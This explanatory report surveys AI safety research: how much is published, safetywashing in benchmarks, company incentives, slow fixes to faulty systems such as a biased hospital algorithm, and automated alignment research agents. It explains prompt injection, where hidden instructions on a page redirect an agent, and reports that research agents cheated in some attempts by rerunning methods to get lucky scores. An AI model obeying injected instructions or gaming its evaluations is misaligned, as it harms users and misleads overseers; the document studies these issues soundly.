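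The same average bias can do different damage depending on how it is spread across employers. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier version of the employer study, in which 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions. An applicant rejected by one of those firms could do better elsewhere, but if employers share a model, she may face the same bias everywhere. On the other hand, a developer can correct a shared model for every employer at once, which is much easier than changing the habits of thousands of managers. Replacing human decisions with a shared model therefore makes it more important to test the model and repair it quickly.

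Narayanan and Kapoor argue instead that AI spreads slowly where the stakes are high because safety concerns and regulation limit its use. They listed about 50 uses of prediction in decisions about individuals, such as estimating the risk that someone will commit a crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods, and none used the type of model behind chat assistants.

The evidence from lending partly supports them, since none of the banks in the European Central Bank's workshops used generative AI for credit scoring. But most of those banks' scoring models use decision trees, so more complex methods have reached at least one important field. Old methods can also do harm, because the 50 uses have become widespread and a simple model that many agencies use can wrong as many people as a complex one. The sepsis tool reached hospitals despite the safety limits.

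The argument works best where an institution decides whether to adopt AI and a regulator oversees it. Someone who asks a chat assistant about a headache needs nobody's approval. Narayanan and Kapoor note that although 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. This low share is a good reason to expect slow economic change, but people ask for much of their advice about money and health outside work hours, and a single conversation can do harm.

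Where adoption is slow, this is partly because of safety work, such as validating models and reviewing medical devices. So slow adoption is no reason to do less of that work. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want regulation wherever AI gets new high-stakes uses.

### Everyday harms or advanced AI first

People who agree that AI safety needs more work still disagree about which harms should come first. The case for everyday harms is that they are happening now, to identifiable people, and researchers can measure whether a fix works. The case for putting advanced AI first is that its harms could be far more severe and impossible to reverse. A 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident that kills a billion people amounts to 100,000 expected deaths, which would outweigh a very large number of cases of overcharging. Fixes made after such an accident would be too late, so the research has to be finished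 beforehand. But the 1 in 10,000 figure is invented, and there are no past cases from which to estimate the real probability.

Much of the disagreement is about how AI will develop. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. If so, society would have many chances to intervene, and the speed of technical progress would matter less. They contrast this view with *AI 2027*, a scenario by writers who expect AI to transform the world much sooner. *AI is not normal technology* replies that AI's effects may well be gradual at first, but that this wouldn't make AI continuous with past technologies. That point is correct, but it doesn't settle the disagreement, since a slow start is compatible with either view.

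Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues have since found that AI changed people's views on policy more than elite debaters did. This result makes the prediction look less secure, although changing people's views on a policy is different from getting them to act against their own interests.

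People can also reject the fears about advanced AI without neglecting everyday harms. A review in the legal journal Jotwell notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't apply to laws against the harms of today's generative AI, such as misinformation and deepfakes.

Some research helps make both current products and more capable future systems safer. Sycophancy makes an assistant a poor mortgage adviser, and it is also a simple example of training that rewards something the developer didn't want. That kind of training error would be far more dangerous in a more capable system. Work on current and future systems also requires reliable ways to check a model's answers. Developers often use one language model to grade another because human graders are too slow and expensive. Kim and colleagues found that these graders overrate models less accurate than themselves, partly because a grader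 accepts a wrong answer when it would have made the same mistake. This is a problem both for a bank checking its customer assistant and for a laboratory that wants one AI system to supervise another.

Elsewhere the two agendas have little in common. Collecting better data on people with short credit histories and researching how to contain an advanced model that resists human control are separate projects, and neither would help the other. A funder with money for only one has to choose between them. The choice between agendas matters less when the money goes to better graders or to monitoring deployed systems, since both agendas can use that work.

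## How much safety research is done and what companies choose to study

Safety research is a small part of AI research by any count. Its exact share, and whether that share is growing, depend on whether the count includes subjects such as bias in credit scoring or only the dangers of advanced models.

### Counting the papers

The best-known figure, that safety makes up about 2% of AI research, comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, and is now out of date. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimated that researchers released about 45,000 safety articles between 2018 and 2023, and that output grew 312% over the period. Safety's share stayed small because the rest of AI research also grew.

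ETO's data now run from 2019 to 2024 and imply that about 3% of AI articles are about safety. US-based authors contributed to 11,829 safety articles, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles altogether. Authors based in China contributed to 459,932 articles on AI as a whole, or 25%, which implies a total of about 1.84 million.

The rise from 2% to 3% may not be real. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* explains that the new figures reflect changes to the underlying database, including its records of where authors work. The old edition implied about 13,500 US safety articles. The new edition has fewer, even though it replaces 2018 with 2024, when output was presumably higher. Comparisons within the new edition are more reliable. Between 2019 and 2024, US safety articles grew 66%, while all US articles on AI grew 35%. In China, safety articles grew 365%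 and all AI articles grew 119%.

ETO defines safety research broadly, as research on making AI systems do their intended job in real-world conditions with minimal adverse side effects. This includes work on unwanted bias, and one of ETO's examples is a credit-scoring algorithm that discriminates illegally. The definition leaves out indirect effects, so an experiment on whether a feed makes people more hostile to their political opponents might not count. ETO trained a classifier on its staff's judgments to apply the definition, and it describes the results as estimates.

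Even this broad category is small compared with research on some uses of AI. ETO counts nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine over the same six years, about three and a half times the number of safety articles across all fields. Some articles probably belong to both groups, and many of the medical articles describe systems that no hospital uses.

A 2026 count of papers at three major machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) found much faster growth in safety research, narrowly defined. A language model used titles and abstracts to sort all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 into four classes: safety, which covers advanced models and misalignment; truthfulness, reliability and explanation; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. The papers closest to everyday decisions, such as those on why an assistant invents pension rules or why a credit model underestimates one group's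 chances of repaying, would therefore normally fall outside the safety class.

| Year | Safety papers | Other papers | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,692 | 0.3% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,518 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,535 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 11,505 | 6.1% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 10,980 | 8.3% |

The 2026 totals are incomplete because NeurIPS takes place late in the year. The share is easier to compare with earlier years because it has been similar at all three conferences.

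From 2023 to 2025, the number of safety papers grew by a factor of 744/101, or about 7.4. The doubling time was

24 months / log₂(744/101) ≈ 8.3 months.

The number of safety papers nearly quadrupled in the first year and doubled in the second, so this average overstates the more recent growth. Over the same two years, the number of other papers grew by only 77%, from 6,518 to 11,505. However, that was an increase of 4,987 papers, compared with 643 on safety, or almost eight other papers for each additional safety paper. Many of those other papers will never lead to a product, so the ratio doesn't show how much new work they create for safety researchers.

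The trend is different when safety is defined broadly. Stanford HAI used keywords to find papers on privacy, fairness, transparency and safety at six conferences. The number rose from 329 in 2019 to 1,521 in 2025, but they made up about 8% of papers at the large general conferences, roughly the same share as in 2019. Papers on fairness and bias increased by 13% in 2025, to 462. The total number of papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS rose by 38% that year, so fairness research is probably shrinking as a share of the field.

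The share of research on safety in the narrow sense rose sharply while the share in the broad sense stayed flat. Subtracting one count from the other isn't a reliable way to tell whether narrow-sense safety has crowded out research on fairness, because a keyword search and a language model will classify many papers differently.

The narrow-sense papers are also concentrated in a few subjects, with three making up 73% of the 2,328 safety papers in the conference count. Of these, 657 were about interpretability, which means working out what happens inside a model, 457 were about alignment training, which means training a model to behave as its developers intend, and 584 were about attacks on models or red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behavior. Researchers can do nearly all of this work in a laboratory, without seeing how anyone uses a product. Only 53 papers were about monitoring.

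### People and money

Stephen McAleese estimated in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and another 500 on policy and other non-technical work. His total for 2022 was about 400, so the field grew by about 40% a year, much slower than the growth in papers.

One reason for the difference is that many people who write safety papers work outside the organizations that specialize in safety. When 954 of the 2026 safety papers in the conference count were checked for links to a list of safety organizations and funders, only 150 had any. The rest presumably came largely from academics and company researchers who also work on other subjects. A headcount of specialists leaves out these people and the validators who check credit models at banks. It could also become a worse guide to output if AI systems take over part of the research.

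Grants for narrow-sense research come largely from one foundation, Open Philanthropy. It is credited in 120 of the conference safety papers, while the next-largest philanthropic funder is credited in 10. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy planned to give about $40 million for technical safety research over five months. The field could lose many of its projects if the foundation changed its priorities.

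Companies probably spend more than this on making their own AI systems safe to use. In a survey reported by Stanford HAI, 41% of organizations with annual revenue of at least $30 billion expected to invest $25 million or more in responsible AI, which included specialist staff, technical systems and legal services. Two such investments would together exceed the Open Philanthropy grants. But even $50 million would be less than 0.2% of annual revenue for a company of that size, and much of the money pays for compliance rather than research that other companies could use. Most organizations with revenue below $1 billion expected to invest less than $5 million.

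More money would only partly solve the problem. When asked about the main obstacles to responsible AI, 59% of the organizations named gaps in knowledge and training, and 48% named limited resources or budgets. A lender whose staff don't know how to use existing fairness methods, for example, would gain little from new fairness research.

### Why better safety scores can mislead

Neither the share of papers nor their doubling time measures progress, since a paper may not solve any safety problem. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that many scores on safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, largely reflect a model's general capability. This limits their use as a seemingly more direct measure of progress.

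The researchers first calculated one capability score for each model. They took the results of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and put them on the same scale. Then they used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of results that varies most from one model to another. This single sum accounted for about 71% of the variation. A very small model scored −7.56, and one of the largest scored 4.85.

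Next they ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. If no models tie, this rank correlation is

*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models have capability ranks of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and safety ranks of 1, 3, 2, 4 and 5. Two of them are out by one place, so *ρ* = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. With a correlation this high, a developer could expect to climb the safety ranking just by training a larger model.

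Developers often treat two benchmarks of how well an assistant satisfies people's preferences as measures of alignment. Scores on these benchmarks had correlations of 79% and 62% with capability, about as high as the average correlation of 68% between one capability benchmark and another. The scores also rose with the computing power used in training. Ren and colleagues call it safetywashing when a company presents a general improvement of this kind as progress on safety.

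"Safetywashing", a 2024 paper, found that about half of the safety benchmarks it examined were closely tied to capability. Bias and sycophancy, which both matter in everyday decisions, were exceptions. Bias was only weakly related to capability, and more capable models were more sycophantic. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may differ. Still, developers have little reason to expect that a more capable model will be fairer to loan applicants or less inclined to flatter users, so these faults need separate research.

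Improvements on a safety benchmark can be useful even when scores correlate highly with general capability. If a more capable assistant makes fewer mistakes about drug doses, its users are safer, whatever the developer calls the change. The correlation matters for estimating how much the safety research added. Suppose a developer's old model scored 70 on a safety benchmark and its new one scores 82, but other models as capable as the new one typically score 80. The developer's safety work may then account for only about 2 of the 12 extra points.

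Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark also report its correlation with capability. They rightly don't treat a low correlation as proof of quality, since random scores would also correlate weakly with capability.

### What companies and universities publish

Strauss and colleagues compared what companies and universities study. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written by researchers at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six US universities. About one in eight of the papers (1,178) dealt with safety and reliability.

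Safety made up 16% of companies' papers, compared with 12% of universities'. But company safety research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models, while research on ethics and bias had far more influence at universities. When Strauss and colleagues had two language models sort the papers on testing, only about 15% to 35% dealt substantively with systems after deployment. That range is rough because the models couldn't classify many of the papers.

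Strauss and colleagues then searched titles and abstracts for words related to eight high-risk subjects. They divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counts as half a paper for OpenAI. Counted this way, the universities produced 3,578 papers on generative AI and the companies 1,527. The table gives results for six of the eight subjects, with shares calculated from these totals.

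| Subject | University papers | Company papers | Share of university papers | Share of company papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Medical | 53 | 9 | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Accuracy, such as invented facts | 28 | 24 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Effects on behavior, such as sycophancy | 16 | 6 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 16 | 5 | 0.4% | 0.3% |
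| All eight subjects | 217 | 67 | 6% | 4% |

The 4% and 6% are shares of all generative AI papers, so they don't show how much of companies' safety research covers high-risk uses. Only 18% of the finance papers in the table were about safety, which is roughly eight papers in five years from eleven of the most prominent institutions in the field. For medicine it was 26%, or about 16 papers.

The keywords were crude. A paper counted as finance only if it contained "finance" or "financial", so the search would miss a study of bias in mortgage approvals that used neither word, but would include one on predicting share prices that used either. The medical keywords were "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", and a study of patients who ask a chat assistant about their symptoms might contain none of them. Different keywords could easily widen or close a gap of two percentage points.

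The sample also excludes much of the research on credit. Most papers had to mention a term such as "language model", "GPT" or "transformer" in the title or abstract to be included. Most of the European banks' credit models described earlier use decision trees, so research on those models would rarely qualify. The figures are therefore better evidence about research on chat assistants than on lending.

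Some gaps are too large for the choice of keywords to explain easily. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering, among the main safeguards in actual products. None of the papers on behavior covered the risk that people become addicted to a chatbot or form a relationship with it, although families had already sued Character.AI over bots that allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves.

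What companies choose to study also affects researchers elsewhere. Company papers received an average of 78 citations each, compared with 22 for university papers. The nine company papers on finance received slightly more citations than the 36 from universities.

### How companies steer research

Companies have most of what researchers need to study advanced AI. Industry produced 87 of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI lists for 2025, but only about 11% of AI publications in 2024. Developers released 80 of the 95 models without their training code. University researchers can still test these models by asking them questions, but they would struggle to trace a fault to the training that caused it or to check a developer's claim to have fixed it.

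A company's managers decide which projects get staff and computing power, and how long testers have before a release. OpenAI made an unusually specific commitment in July 2023, when it promised its new Superalignment team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by that date, to use over four years. The team was set up to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves.

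The team lasted less than a year. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members to other teams. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. *Fortune*, citing unnamed sources, reported that the team had never received the share it was promised. Those accounts come largely from people unhappy with the outcome, but OpenAI hasn't published figures showing how much computing power the team received.

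Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the computing power it set aside would have become a smaller share of its total as the company expanded. The promise covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. According to Stanford HAI, the world's computing capacity for AI has grown about 3.3-fold a year. If OpenAI's had grown at that rate, a fifth of its 2023 capacity would have been under 2% of its capacity two years later. Promising a fixed share of each year's capacity would have avoided this decline.

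Reorganizing teams can change research even if no one cancels a project. In 2026 OpenAI closed its mission alignment team, a small group set up in 2024 to promote its stated mission of making AI benefit everyone, and moved the members to other roles. Closing a team doesn't necessarily end its work, and a researcher who joins a product team may see more real faults and get fixes to users sooner. But she will also answer to a manager with a launch date to meet, and may have less time for problems that don't affect the next release.

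Strauss and colleagues describe the same trend at Google DeepMind, which has changed from a research laboratory into the developer of the Gemini assistant. Its published output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024. They cite a *Financial Times* report that DeepMind was slowing the release of research to keep a competitive edge. Output also fell at Microsoft and several of the universities, so secrecy may not explain the whole decline. Companies can also restrict outside researchers, since academic partnerships often require company approval before publication.

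Publication rules make it hard to compare companies. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) collected 59 research posts from OpenAI's website, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. Finke then used a language model to classify each one as safety research or not, based on its title. The share of safety research was rising at OpenAI and slightly at Google DeepMind, but falling at Anthropic, which has a reputation as the most safety-minded of the three.

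The result is weak evidence of how the companies divide their effort. A reader pointed out that Anthropic puts many safety posts on a separate website that Finke's analysis had left out, and Finke agreed to add them. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its chat assistant, which lowers its safety share. The companies also keep secret most of their research on improving their best models. A company with 100 safety projects and 900 projects to make its models more capable might publish 80 of the first and 120 of the second. Safety would then make up 40% of its publications but only 10% of its projects.

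ETO's broader count suggests that large US technology companies devote a larger share of their AI articles to safety than the field as a whole. From 2019 to 2024, safety articles made up 7% of Microsoft's AI articles, 8% of Amazon's and 9% of IBM's, compared with an average of about 3% across the field. These shares also exclude work that companies keep secret.

Companies also control the records of what happens after release, which limits the questions anyone else can answer. Anthropic studies conversations with Claude through a tool called Clio. Strauss and colleagues noted in 2025 that it covered only people using Anthropic's own app, not businesses that build their own products on the model. If a pension company offered advice through such a product, this kind of study would miss it.

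Strauss and colleagues propose giving outsiders tiered access, as regulators do with some records of financial trades. For high-risk uses, a company would provide privacy-protected logs of conversations, records of how the system handled each request, and a description of the model version. Verified academics would get limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand the rest. A researcher who saw complaints about insurance advice rise in March could then check whether the company had changed the model in February.

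Companies have a reason not to share their logs, which might become evidence against them in court. Strauss and colleagues therefore propose limiting the liability of firms that share data, as US law does for banks that report suspicious transactions. But such protection could leave injured customers without compensation if drafted too broadly.

Limited samples would also reveal little about rare harms. At the rate of severe distortion that Anthropic estimated for Claude, a random sample of 10,000 conversations would contain about eight cases, too few to show which users or subjects it affects most. The companies would have to search their full logs for such cases and share what they found, or let auditors do so.

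### Whether commerce explains the gaps

Strauss and colleagues attribute the neglect of deployed systems partly to commercial incentives. If they are right, companies are likely to study faults that drive customers away and publish less about faults that mainly create legal risk. Companies devoted twice the share of their papers to accuracy that universities did, which fits this explanation well because customers quickly notice when an assistant invents facts. Companies published proportionally less on medicine, finance and misinformation, where research might reveal harm that customers hadn't noticed.

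Universities also neglected these subjects, even though they don't sell chat assistants. About 6% of their generative AI papers dealt with the eight high-risk subjects, compared with 4% of companies' papers. A direct commercial motive can explain at most that difference. The indirect effect may be larger, since university researchers would probably study real financial advice more often if companies let them see it.

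Strauss and colleagues also blame concern about extreme risks. Researchers who worry that an advanced model might escape human control will naturally study the model itself and see mortgage advice as less urgent. This fits the subjects of the conference papers but doesn't explain what happened to the Superalignment team, whose whole purpose was to prevent extreme risks. If the reports about its computing power are right, the team lost out to other parts of the company, just as a team working on biased advice might have. Concern about extreme risks may therefore influence which subjects safety researchers choose more than how much computing power they get.

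Companies may also study their deployed products without publishing the results. They certainly do some of this work, since they revise their models in response to user feedback. Customers benefit from unpublished fixes too, so a count of papers will understate how much companies fix. But unpublished work helps only one company's users. If one developer discovers that its assistant doesn't ask about credit card debt before recommending that someone overpay a mortgage, its competitors have to discover the same fault themselves. Outsiders also can't tell whether a company that published nothing has studied the problem.

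Another explanation for the popularity of alignment research is that it improves the product. Training an assistant on people's ratings of its answers makes it more obedient, less likely to say something offensive, and more pleasant to use. Ren and colleagues' results fit this explanation, because scores on benchmarks of human preference closely followed general capability. A company would fund much of this work even if it had no interest in safety, so the number of alignment papers it publishes is weak evidence of how much it cares about extreme risks or its customers.

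Research that might make a product less appealing is a better test of a company's motives. Companies have a commercial reason to avoid studying sycophancy, for example, because users tend to prefer flattering answers. Yet companies devoted about the same share of their papers to effects on behavior as universities did, and their six papers received almost three times as many citations as the universities' 16. Anthropic's researchers wrote several of the best-known ones. This is evidence against the idea that companies suppress all research that might hurt sales. The absence of papers on addiction and emotional attachment supports that idea, however, because time spent in conversation is closer than flattery to what some of these companies sell.

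The sample is too small to decide between these explanations, since two or three more papers would noticeably change the company figure. Companies could provide much better evidence by publishing the subject and date of each internal study of their deployed products, even if they kept the results secret. Outsiders couldn't check the findings, but they would learn whether anyone had studied the pension advice.

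## How long it takes to get from a discovered fault to a working fix

A study that finds a fault in an AI assistant's pension advice helps savers only after someone changes the assistant. Getting from a discovered fault to a working fix takes several stages, and different organizations can delay them.

| Stage | What someone has to know | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| The fault enters use | What the system will do, and for whom | The company deploying it |
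| Someone notices | How a large number of people fared, compared with what the system predicted or advised | Whoever holds the records |
| Researchers reproduce it | The system's inputs and outputs, and what happened next | The deploying company, and sometimes the developer |
| Someone tests a remedy | How the system behaves after retraining or a change in its rules | The developer, unless researchers build their own version |
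| Firms adopt it | Whether the remedy works for their own customers | The developer and every firm that uses the system |
| Someone checks that it works | How people fared after the change | The deploying company again |

A company that finds a fault in its own product can complete all six stages without asking anyone for permission. Outsiders often get stuck at the second or third, as researchers did while waiting for the EU's data-access rule to start working.

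How soon someone notices a fault depends mostly on who can see it. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot built into X, produced antisemitic messages after an update relaxed its safety filters. According to Stanford HAI, screenshots spread within hours, and the developer, xAI, removed the content and temporarily suspended Grok's text replies. By contrast, the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) recounts that Epic's sepsis tool was in hundreds of US hospitals before anyone had independently evaluated it. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors had been getting the tool's alerts one patient at a time, and they got none for the cases it missed.

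### An algorithm that mistook low spending for good health

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, had unusually good access to a faulty system. US health systems use the algorithm to choose patients for programs that give people with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. Working with a large academic hospital, the researchers obtained scores for 2013 to 2015, the insurance data behind them, and later health records for 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients.

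The hospital automatically put forward patients with risk scores in the top 3%. At that cutoff, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score.

The algorithm didn't use race. Its developer had trained it to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year, assuming that sick people cost more. But Black patients in the sample cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of conditions, probably because they had more trouble getting care. The cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995, so a developer who looked for bias by comparing predicted with actual costs would have found almost none.

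To measure the effect on patients, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cutoff. The share of Black patients above the cutoff rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual health, which is not known in advance, so it is better evidence of the size of the bias than of what a fix could achieve.

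The researchers then trained three models of their own that differed only in what they predicted.

| What the model predicts | Share of all costs in its top 3% of patients | Share of Black patients in its top 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs, from emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions that flare up | 12.1% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients, which may matter to a hospital that runs the program partly to save money.

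Human review didn't solve the problem either. Doctors could enroll patients with lower scores, but 19.2% of the patients enrolled were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%.

### What happened after publication

PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* reported that Optum, which sells the algorithm, was already working with the researchers on a fix when the study came out in October 2019. The New York Civil Liberties Union reported that the researchers had eliminated 84% of the bias by combining past spending with other measures.

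Optum nevertheless called the study's conclusions misleading, saying that health systems use much more than cost to select patients (Morse, *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*). Its parent company, UnitedHealth Group, told reporters that the model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do", according to Government Technology. The study had also found that the model predicted cost well. The disagreement was over whether anyone should use a cost model to decide who gets extra care. A vendor can reply that its customers make that choice, but the customers may assume that a product sold as a measure of health risk does measure it.

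New York regulators opened an investigation, and two US senators wrote to the heads of major insurers. Then, in February 2024, Obermeyer told a Senate committee in *AI will transform medicine and the health care system* (2024) that many of the biased algorithms his team had studied "remain in use today". If those systems were as old as the scores in the study, their faults had already gone unfixed for more than eight years, including over four years after the researchers published a tested remedy.

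Obermeyer gave no names or numbers, and he co-founded a company that tests medical algorithms, so his testimony is weak evidence of how many hospitals still had the problem. It is better evidence that a study in a leading journal, press coverage and pressure from politicians didn't get every firm to adopt a fix.

He wants public health programs to pay only for algorithms that accurately predict what their developers say they predict. Buyers could check this from the predictions alone, without seeing the code. Such checks may need less data than they once did. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) tested the AEquity method on the same cost problem and needed records from only 1,024 patients to identify the less biased outcome to predict.

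### Hidden instructions, a fault without a complete remedy

Hospitals had a remedy for the cost algorithm but were slow to adopt it. With hidden instructions, the hard part is finding a remedy, because a chat assistant reads its user's request and any web page or message it is working on as one stream of text. If the page or message contains an instruction, the assistant may follow it as though the user had given it.

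The programmer Simon Willison named this kind of attack "prompt injection" in September 2022. At the time, a misled assistant could do little more than give a bad answer, but a misled agent with access to someone's email and payment details can do much more damage. In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like online scams, was unlikely to be fully solved.

Developers can train models to resist these attacks, and they can stop an agent from making payments without its user's approval. But if agents resist 99% of attempts and a million of them read the same malicious page, about 10,000 will still follow its instructions. Attackers also adapt, so a defense that passes today's tests may fail next year. Nobody can say when a complete fix will arrive, so it makes more sense to track how often attacks succeed and how much a misled agent can do.

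### Which results go out of date

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the leader on its index of model capability held the top spot for a median of about seven weeks. Trials and peer review take months. The medical-advice trial was published at least about 15 months after its data collection ended, and at a pace of one change every seven weeks, the lead would change about nine times in 15 months.

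Everyday products change more slowly than this suggests, since many companies keep an older model after a better one comes out. A study of the hospital algorithm, for example, used data from 2013 to 2015 but was still relevant to systems in use in 2024.

Whether an old result still holds after a model update depends on what caused it. The size of the racial gap in a language model's mortgage recommendations and a shopping agent's preference for the top row both come from the model's training, so researchers have to measure them again. But patients leave out symptoms because they don't know which ones matter, and hospitals spend less on Black patients for reasons unrelated to software. A new model can compensate for these problems but doesn't remove them.

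Some weaknesses in models also last for several generations. Stanford HAI reports results from KaBLE, a benchmark of 13,000 questions that tests whether models can tell belief from fact. When the question attributed a false belief to a third person, older models were 79% accurate and newer ones 95%. When the user held the false belief, accuracy was 52.5% for older models and 62.6% for newer ones. The newer models did better on both, but the gap between the two kinds of question grew from 26.5 to 32.4 percentage points. An accuracy figure from a test of one older model would soon have been out of date, but a warning about users' own false beliefs based on that test would have held up.

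Researchers can keep their results useful for longer by testing several models of different ages and publishing the test so that others can rerun it. This is cheap for a set of questions but expensive for a trial with 1,300 people.

### Why incident counts can't measure the lag

Reported AI incidents have risen, though one might hope for fewer if fixes were arriving faster. The AI Incident Database's annual count stayed below 100 until 2022 and reached 362 in 2025. An OECD monitor, which collects incidents automatically from news in many languages, counted 435 in January 2026 alone.

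These counts combine three quantities:

reported incidents = uses × incidents per use × share of incidents reported

If AI use had doubled between 2024 and 2025, while incidents per use fell by 30% and the share of incidents reported rose by 11%, reported incidents would have risen by 55%, as they did in the AI Incident Database. Each use would have been safer, but total harm would have risen by 40%. Under different assumptions, the same 55% rise could have occurred while systems became more dangerous.

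The entries also cover incidents of vastly different scale. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 124* covers the hospital algorithm, which belongs to a class of tools that health systems apply to about 200 million people in the US each year. It counts as one entry, as a single offensive chatbot reply might. Its news reports date from 2019, but the biased scores go back to at least 2013. More entries can therefore mean that people are noticing old faults, which would be progress on one stage of the lag.

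In a survey for Stanford HAI, 8% of organizations said they had experienced AI incidents in 2024, and again 8% in 2025. Among those, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%, and the share that rated their own response as excellent fell from 28% to 18%. Repair might be getting harder, or companies might have become stricter about what they call excellent. These changes are also measured in a small group, since only 8% of the organizations surveyed reported incidents.

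### AI systems that look for fixes

AI may be able to speed up the search for fixes. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) described an agent that reduced sycophancy and other faults with little human work. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) raised the question of how alignment research can keep up as models improve ever faster, and whether models could help.

The largest test so far came in August, from Anthropic's fellowship program. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents ten faults to work on, including sycophancy, invented facts, social bias, privacy violations and prompt injection. For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results, and trained a small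 model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the model on three to five benchmarks.

For each benchmark, the score was the share of the remaining gap that the method closed:

share closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that improves from 0.40 to 0.70 closes half the gap to 1.00. The researchers combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scored zero. This stopped the agents from doing well by fixing one narrow version of a fault. The agents never saw the test questions, and a monitor checked their code for shortcuts.

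The agents found methods that reduced all ten faults. The best method for each fault also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents hadn't known about. The fixes worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, which makes them more useful when models change quickly.

But "mitigated" covers a wide range of results. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception. On sycophancy, two runs of the full system, used as comparisons in a later experiment, closed only 23% and 29%.

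### The comparison with human researchers

The 28 human researchers had an average of 2.5 years' experience in technical AI safety, and each had written a paper on at least one of the faults. They had up to eight hours to develop a method, and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten faults. On each of the seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. On deception, the best human idea closed 20% of the gap. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

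Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The humans couldn't see how their ideas performed and revise them, which is most of what the agents did. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually inflated by luck. If all 150 methods were equally good and each measurement had a random error of 2 points, the top-scoring one would still appear about 5 points better than it was. That is far too small to explain the gap between 85% and 20%, but it could matter when results are closer.

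In a fairer comparison, 30 runs started from a human's idea and 30 from an idea the agents chose themselves. The two groups did about equally well, which suggests that, for faults with good benchmarks, the agents didn't need an experienced researcher to tell them where to start.

Some of the fixes may have had side effects that the study couldn't measure precisely. It rejected any method that significantly reduced a model's general abilities, but its check could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, including prompt injection. Customers would notice if a fix that made an assistant ignore malicious instructions also made it worse at following theirs.

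The researchers found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. None of the winning methods involved cheating.

Most of the tests used models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, far smaller than a leading chat assistant. In Chen and colleagues' one trial on a larger commercial model, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours fixing an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The fixed model scored 65% on a simulated audit of all ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is impressive for 60 hours, but the early version had already had some safety training. In the audits of the smaller models, another Claude model played both the user and the judge, so those results are subject to the known weaknesses of AI graders.

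### Stages that still need people

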